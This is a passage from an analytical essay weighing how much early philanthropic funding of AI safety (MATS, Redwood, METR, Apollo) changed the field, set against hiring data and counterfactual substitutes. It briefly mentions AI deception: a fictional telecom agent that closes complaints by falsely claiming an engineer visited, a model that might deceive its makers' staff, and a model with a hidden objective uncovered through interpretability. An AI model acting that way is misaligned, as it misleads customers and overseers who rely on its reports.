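If early money built the places that trained and hired late entrants, then late entrants benefited from it too. That would weaken the argument about ChatGPT, which relies on them as evidence of what would have happened without early funding.

Adam Kaufman, for example, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club, met Shlegeris at one of the club's retreats, applied to MATS, spent the programme at Redwood and stayed. Kaufman thinks that meeting Shlegeris was probably decisive for getting the job, and that an internship at Redwood was necessary. Without early funding, Kaufman could still have grown alarmed about language models, but could not have interned at Redwood.

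MATS has trained 446 people in about four years and says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, which would be about 45 people. Its mentors have included staff of Redwood, METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute. When the Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022, the program had seven mentors, including Beth Barnes, who went on to lead METR. Bergal and colleagues report that junior researchers then had very few ways to try alignment work. Many openings were informal arrangements that began with an unsolicited email or a conversation at a conference.

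This is a problem for anyone comparing early grantees with late entrants, because the early funding also had some effect on the late entrants. Statisticians call this interference. If a vaccine also protects the neighbours of the people who get it, comparing the two groups makes the vaccine look less effective than it is.

Tomas's case shows how much this could matter. Without a grant, he had a 10% chance a year of entering the field before ChatGPT and a 40% chance a year afterwards. Suppose half of the later chance depended on programmes and employers that early money had built. Without any early funding, his yearly chance after ChatGPT would have been 20%. His chance of still being outside the field at the end of 2026 would then rise from 8% to 24%, and the expected time he gained from early funding would rise from 4.5 years to 5.1.

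The 40% assumption is correct for a funder asking what its own grant to Tomas achieved, because MATS and Redwood would have been there for him in 2023 with or without that grant. The 20% assumption is correct for someone asking what early funding achieved as a whole. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against any single grant than against the whole effort. The number of years gained is similar under both assumptions, since most of those years fall before 2023, but the chance that he would never have come is three times as high under the 20% assumption.

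Nobody knows whether half is the right share. The share would be zero for Hogarth, who used none of these programmes, and close to one for someone whose only way in was a MATS place. Newcomers who attended MATS might have found another route without it, just as early grantees might have without their grants.

The programmes also needed a lot of later money. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists gifts of $11.8 million and $3.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone, while Open Philanthropy's three grants to MATS up to November 2022 totalled about $3.3 million. Current donors paid for each summer 2026 fellow's housing, meals, $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. The early grants contributed a programme with mentors and experienced staff, which later donors could expand much faster than they could have created a new one.

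### How long would substitutes have taken?

Sceptics can accept all of this and still reply that ChatGPT would have led somebody else to build such organisations. AI companies had money and an interest in safe products, governments were worried, and rich donors began to take notice. Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street have all given to METR. Without the early funding, some of these people would surely have tried to fill the gap.

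Private money for newcomers became harder to get at first. The Long-Term Future Fund received 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023. It raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available, and estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. In July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still passed. Someone with Hobbhahn's plans who applied for a first grant in mid-2023 would have faced more competition for less money than Hobbhahn did in February 2022.

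Two dates roughly mark when large new sources of money appeared. The British government's taskforce, which had an initial £100 million, got its chair in June 2023. In October 2024, METR announced its first funding on an institutional scale, which came through the Audacious Project, an initiative based at TED. The table shows the delay if a substitute for each organisation had started on one of those dates.

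| Organisation | Actual start | Delay if a substitute began in June 2023 | Delay if it began in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | Mid-2021 | About 2 years | Over 3 years |
| METR | During 2022 | 6 to 17 months | 22 to 33 months |
| Apollo | May 2023 | 1 month | 17 months |

The shorter delays are probably too short. A government can announce a taskforce in a day, but then has to find people who can test models, and in this scenario Redwood and ARC Evals would not have trained any. Apollo's one-month delay is especially hard to believe because it assumes that Hobbhahn or someone else already had a plan and a team, and Hobbhahn developed both at MATS. The longer delays could be wrong in either direction. A worried donor might have acted before October 2024, but the Audacious Project was supporting an organisation with an established record and might have waited longer to back a new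 one.

A delay of 6 to 17 months would have hurt METR, because a proposal has more influence before companies have settled on their own rules. METR set out its proposal for tying safeguards to measured abilities in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. With the delay, it would have appeared between March 2024 and February 2025. By February 2025, METR could already list safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Some of them would presumably have written policies without METR, though perhaps weaker ones.

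The quality of a substitute would have depended on who built it. AI companies could have moved fastest, and they might have done research like Redwood's nearly as well. In 2021, Redwood's leaders thought company laboratories were a reasonable place for alignment work, less likely to fail than a specialist organisation but also less likely to have great success. A company is a poor substitute for METR, whose work includes reviewing companies' own accounts of how dangerous their models are. METR accepts free use of companies' models but takes no money from them, so that its judgements stay independent.

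A government could have offered that independence, and with £100 million Britain could easily have employed all eight of Apollo's founding team. Their work on deception might then have started only slightly later, inside the taskforce. This makes the sceptics' reply fairly convincing for Apollo. It is weakest for Redwood, because early donors funded it in 2021 and 2022, when neither governments nor most of the later donors had shown any interest in doing so.

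## Would other people have led as well?

Redwood exists because donors funded it in 2021, so its chief executive clearly got that post because of early funding. But how much the field gained depends on what would have happened to the work if someone else had needed to do it.

If Marta had not received her grant, her institute would have put a runner-up in charge of evaluations. That person might have been just as good, but could also have been less capable, started later, or had different priorities. If a year of Marta's work is worth 100 units, four years are worth 400. A runner-up who starts at once but does the job 70% as well would produce 280 units over the same period, a loss of 120. If the government needs a year to find someone equally good, the loss is 100. A third candidate might be equally good and ready to start, but care mostly about deepfakes, and build an excellent team to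 detect them that never tests a model for dangerous abilities. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would count that as a loss of nearly all 400 units, while someone more worried about fraud might count it as a gain.

### Many juniors and few people to manage them

The supply of newcomers is now very large for the size of the field. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number McAleese counted working in the entire field in 2025. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so quite a few capable people presumably don't get in.

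Experienced people are much harder to find. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, and that each could mentor only a few before quality suffered. Many organisations therefore hired only people who could work almost unsupervised, even when they had money for more staff. The finding rests on interviewees' impressions, and MATS has an interest in how people see the job market. But a training programme gains little by saying that juniors are plentiful, which makes the finding more believable.

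However, employers may mean different things by experience. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that the hardest people to find included good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. But respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty to start being useful, and Barnes concludes that nobody needs ten years. If they are right, a civil servant who took up AI in 2023 could have replaced an early grantee in many policy posts by 2025.

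There is even less evidence about leaders. Żurek had heard of a few organisations that spent a long time looking for a head, but found no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders or founders. A shortage would also be easy to miss, because if a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, and outsiders will see only that the post is filled. Żurek, who had been around AI safety for only four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so these accounts are not fully independent of one another.

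Even so, a junior researcher in 2026 seems easier to replace than a leader was in 2022. If a fellow turns down a research job today, many others are waiting for it. In 2022 the field had about 400 people. If one in 20 could have run an organisation, there were about 20 such people, and several were already running one. Doubts about how much another fellowship place adds in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how much a grant added in 2019.

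Today's shortage doesn't prove that there was one before ChatGPT, because organisations now have far more money and need more managers. In 2019 there were few able candidates, but also few posts. Today's shortage exists partly because few people entered the field early. Anyone with five years' experience of AI safety at the end of 2026 must have started by 2021. If employers really need that experience, the early entrants are hard to replace now, whether or not a grant brought them in.

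Employers may also overlook people who could do the job. When 80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of organisations, roughly half of the people eventually hired were never in its database. Its *Half-year update* counts 647 people in late 2025 whom hiring managers had not known of and contacted after its headhunters identified them. Most were presumably never hired, but the figure suggests that a manager who can't think of a substitute may not have searched widely. The update also reports that 80,000 Hours' public job board supplied about 21% of the top candidates at 45 organisations, and that the number of weaker applicants from it had grown since 2024, so a larger pool of applicants may include few additional people who could do the work.

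### How good is the runner-up?

Even if many strong people apply, the best of them may not be replaceable. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) argues that this depends on how ability is distributed among the applicants.

Suppose applicants' ability follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores. The best of 10 applicants will then beat the second best by about 8 points on average, and the best of 1,000 will do so by only about 4. But in some kinds of work, a few people produce many times as much as the typical worker. Under one standard model of this (a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 3), the second-best applicant's expected output is two-thirds of the best applicant's, whether 10 people apply or 1,000. The expected absolute gap is more than four times as large with 1,000 applicants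 as with 10.

Both calculations assume that the employer can tell who is best. If interviewers make errors as large as those of the senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues, they will often hire the second or fifth best person by mistake. The expected loss from missing their first choice is then smaller than the true gap between the best candidates.

Some employers have estimated the gap. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked leaders of effective altruism organisations, not only those working on AI, to put a money value on their hires.

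| Average estimate | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first choice over the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Value of a hire over an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Implied worth of the second choice, as a share of the first | 67% | 69% |

The last row follows from the other two if the typical hire is the first choice. By this measure, senior runners-up are no weaker relative to the first choice than junior ones, which counts against inferring from the shortage of senior people that leaders are irreplaceable. Employers lose five times as much when they miss a senior first choice as when they miss a junior one only because they value the senior post five times as highly.

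But the comparison covers only searches that produced a second choice, and some don't. If one senior search in five would have left the post empty, the average loss rises from $455,000 to about $654,000, or from 31% of the value of the post to 45%. One recruiter with more than six years' experience in effective altruism organisations described many rounds that ended this way because nobody came close to the top candidate, and could not remember a round in which the top two were indistinguishable.

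These figures are probably too high for a typical hire. The median estimate of the senior gap was $225,000, half the average, so a few very large answers account for much of the average. Employers may also overrate somebody they have just chosen. In the earlier example, three grantees each gained two years as a leader. Even a reduced figure would make replacement less complete than that example assumed. Their grants added 0.6 years of a leader's work if the runner-up was 90% as good, and 1.9 years if the runner-up was 69% as good.

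Asking about a particular hire would be better than asking about hires in general, but almost nobody has done it. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours had come close, with 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. This suggests that the employers would have hired someone else or nobody, but it doesn't show how much worse off they would have been. Thomas-Walters proposes asking managers, at the time of each hire, who else reached the final stage and what the managers would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

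Boards that appointed a director in 2021 could still try to judge whether another candidate on the shortlist would have led as well, though hindsight might bias them. Founders weren't chosen from a shortlist, so there are no other candidates to compare them with. Anyone who started Apollo in its founders' place would have had to come up with the idea themselves.

### Would safety work have come anyway?

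People also disagree about whether the field as a whole was replaceable. David Manheim has written a fictional history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Nick Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, and in which Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry about AI. In this history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories develop language models slowly, sell them as dull office software, and see little reason to pay for training on human preferences. They discover late that much larger models work much better. By then hardware is powerful and plentiful, so progress is faster than it was in reality. By the time safety seems urgent, people are already handing control of infrastructure and decisions to AI systems.

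Manheim offers this as a story, not as evidence, in reply to people who blame early safety thinkers for speeding up AI and assume the world would have had more time without them. The reply is somewhat persuasive, since extra years do little for safety if nobody uses them to work on it.

But the story can't show whether other people would have raised the alarm, because it assumes they wouldn't have. In a world with models as capable as PaLM, which alarmed Hinton, it is hard to believe that no scientist of his standing would have reacted the same way. The story is also mostly about events before the grants. DeepMind and OpenAI both existed before the AI Fellowship, MATS or most of the Long-Term Future Fund's awards. Even if Manheim is right about the early thinkers, the people funded between 2018 and 2022 could have been much easier to replace.

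By contrast, the forum commenter who doubted that campaigners had influenced the Australian government argues more generally that commercial and political need would have produced much the same work. On this view, companies would have paid for interpretability, which is research into how AI models work inside, because customers don't want a black box. Any firm selling a reliable product would also have looked for rogue behaviour. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar long before anyone funded research on them.

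This assumes that companies need to solve the same problems that worry safety researchers, which is often true. In Manheim's story, a telecom company's AI agent learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited, and the company has to apologise once customers notice. Commercial pressure deals reasonably well with such failures. It is much weaker when a failure doesn't harm the company until it is too late, or when it harms other people instead. For example, a company has little to gain from showing that its next model might deceive the company's own staff.

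Comparing companies offers a rough test. If customer demand were the main reason for interpretability research, companies with similar customers should do similar amounts of it. Another participant in the discussion quickly searched citations to recent papers, and expected almost any definition of interpretability to put Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with other companies far behind. If that ranking is right, something besides demand affects how much of this research companies do, and their leaders' concerns are an obvious candidate. But the search was crude, and some companies publish more than others.

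Defenders of the field sometimes answer sceptics with evidence that the research works, but such evidence doesn't show whether somebody else would have developed the same methods a little later. One experiment, for example, gives a good reason to value interpretability. Teams with access to a model's internals and training data uncovered an objective that its makers had hidden, whereas a team that could only question the model did not.

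Politicians would surely have acted on AI without the early safety researchers, since voters care about jobs and fraud. The institutes they set up might have resembled the one run by Marta's rival, who focused on deepfakes. They would have been well staffed and aimed at harms people could already see. Much of the disagreement about whether such institutes would have been adequate substitutes therefore comes down to how likely a catastrophe is, since people who think one is likely will see the most important work as left undone.

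### Did the first leaders keep others out?

Some early leaders may have discouraged people who would have led better or taken the field in a more useful direction. The cases considered so far include only runners-up who would have been at best as good as the grantee.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from medicine and biology. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. An algorithm that groups papers by topic identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked. The study compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive, matching on the scientist's age and on the journal, year and citations of the scientist's papers. The two sets of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths.

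After the scientists died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by around 5%, though that could be chance. The increase was largest for the most influential work, with non-collaborators publishing about 38% more papers that later ranked among the top 1% by citations. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

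The stars had not been blocking these people in any obvious way. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on panels that award research grants, and another three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% after the death of a more cited star, compared with 4% after that of a less cited one. In the subfields of the most cited stars, it rose by 19% where the star's collaborators held a small share of the research funding and by 9% where they held a large share, but that difference is not statistically clear.

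Some of this seems to apply to AI safety. According to Żurek, well over half of the field's philanthropic money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some broad types of project. Teichman's interviewees relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. This is a sensible way to avoid bad hires, but it favours people who already know the incumbents. Żurek also says that would-be founders usually earn credibility through research, which filters out people whose main talent is management. Early funders who chose people for their mathematical ability or doctorates may have given the field leaders who were better at research than at management, and made it harder for others to compete with them.

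The comparison fails in several respects. The stars were typically 61 when they died and had spent decades at the top of established subfields, whereas many early AI safety grantees were in their twenties and had few rivals to deter. Several grantees also worked to bring people into the field, through MATS and similar programmes, and it nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025. That growth makes it unlikely that incumbents kept out large numbers of newcomers, though they could still have influenced which questions newcomers worked on. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently.

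The study also doesn't show that a subfield is better off without its star, because its counts leave out the star's own papers, which would have continued had the star lived. Read in reverse, its main result is that subfields with a living star have about 8% fewer papers from outsiders and 26% more from collaborators. If an AI safety leader deterred outsiders to that extent, that would be a reason to give the leader somewhat less credit, but not to blame them, unless the deterred outsiders would have had the best ideas.

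Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a young field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. The newcomers in their data did not increase their total output, since the papers they wrote in the dead star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. If different people had led AI safety from 2019, the field might likewise have differed more in which problems it studied than in how much research it produced.
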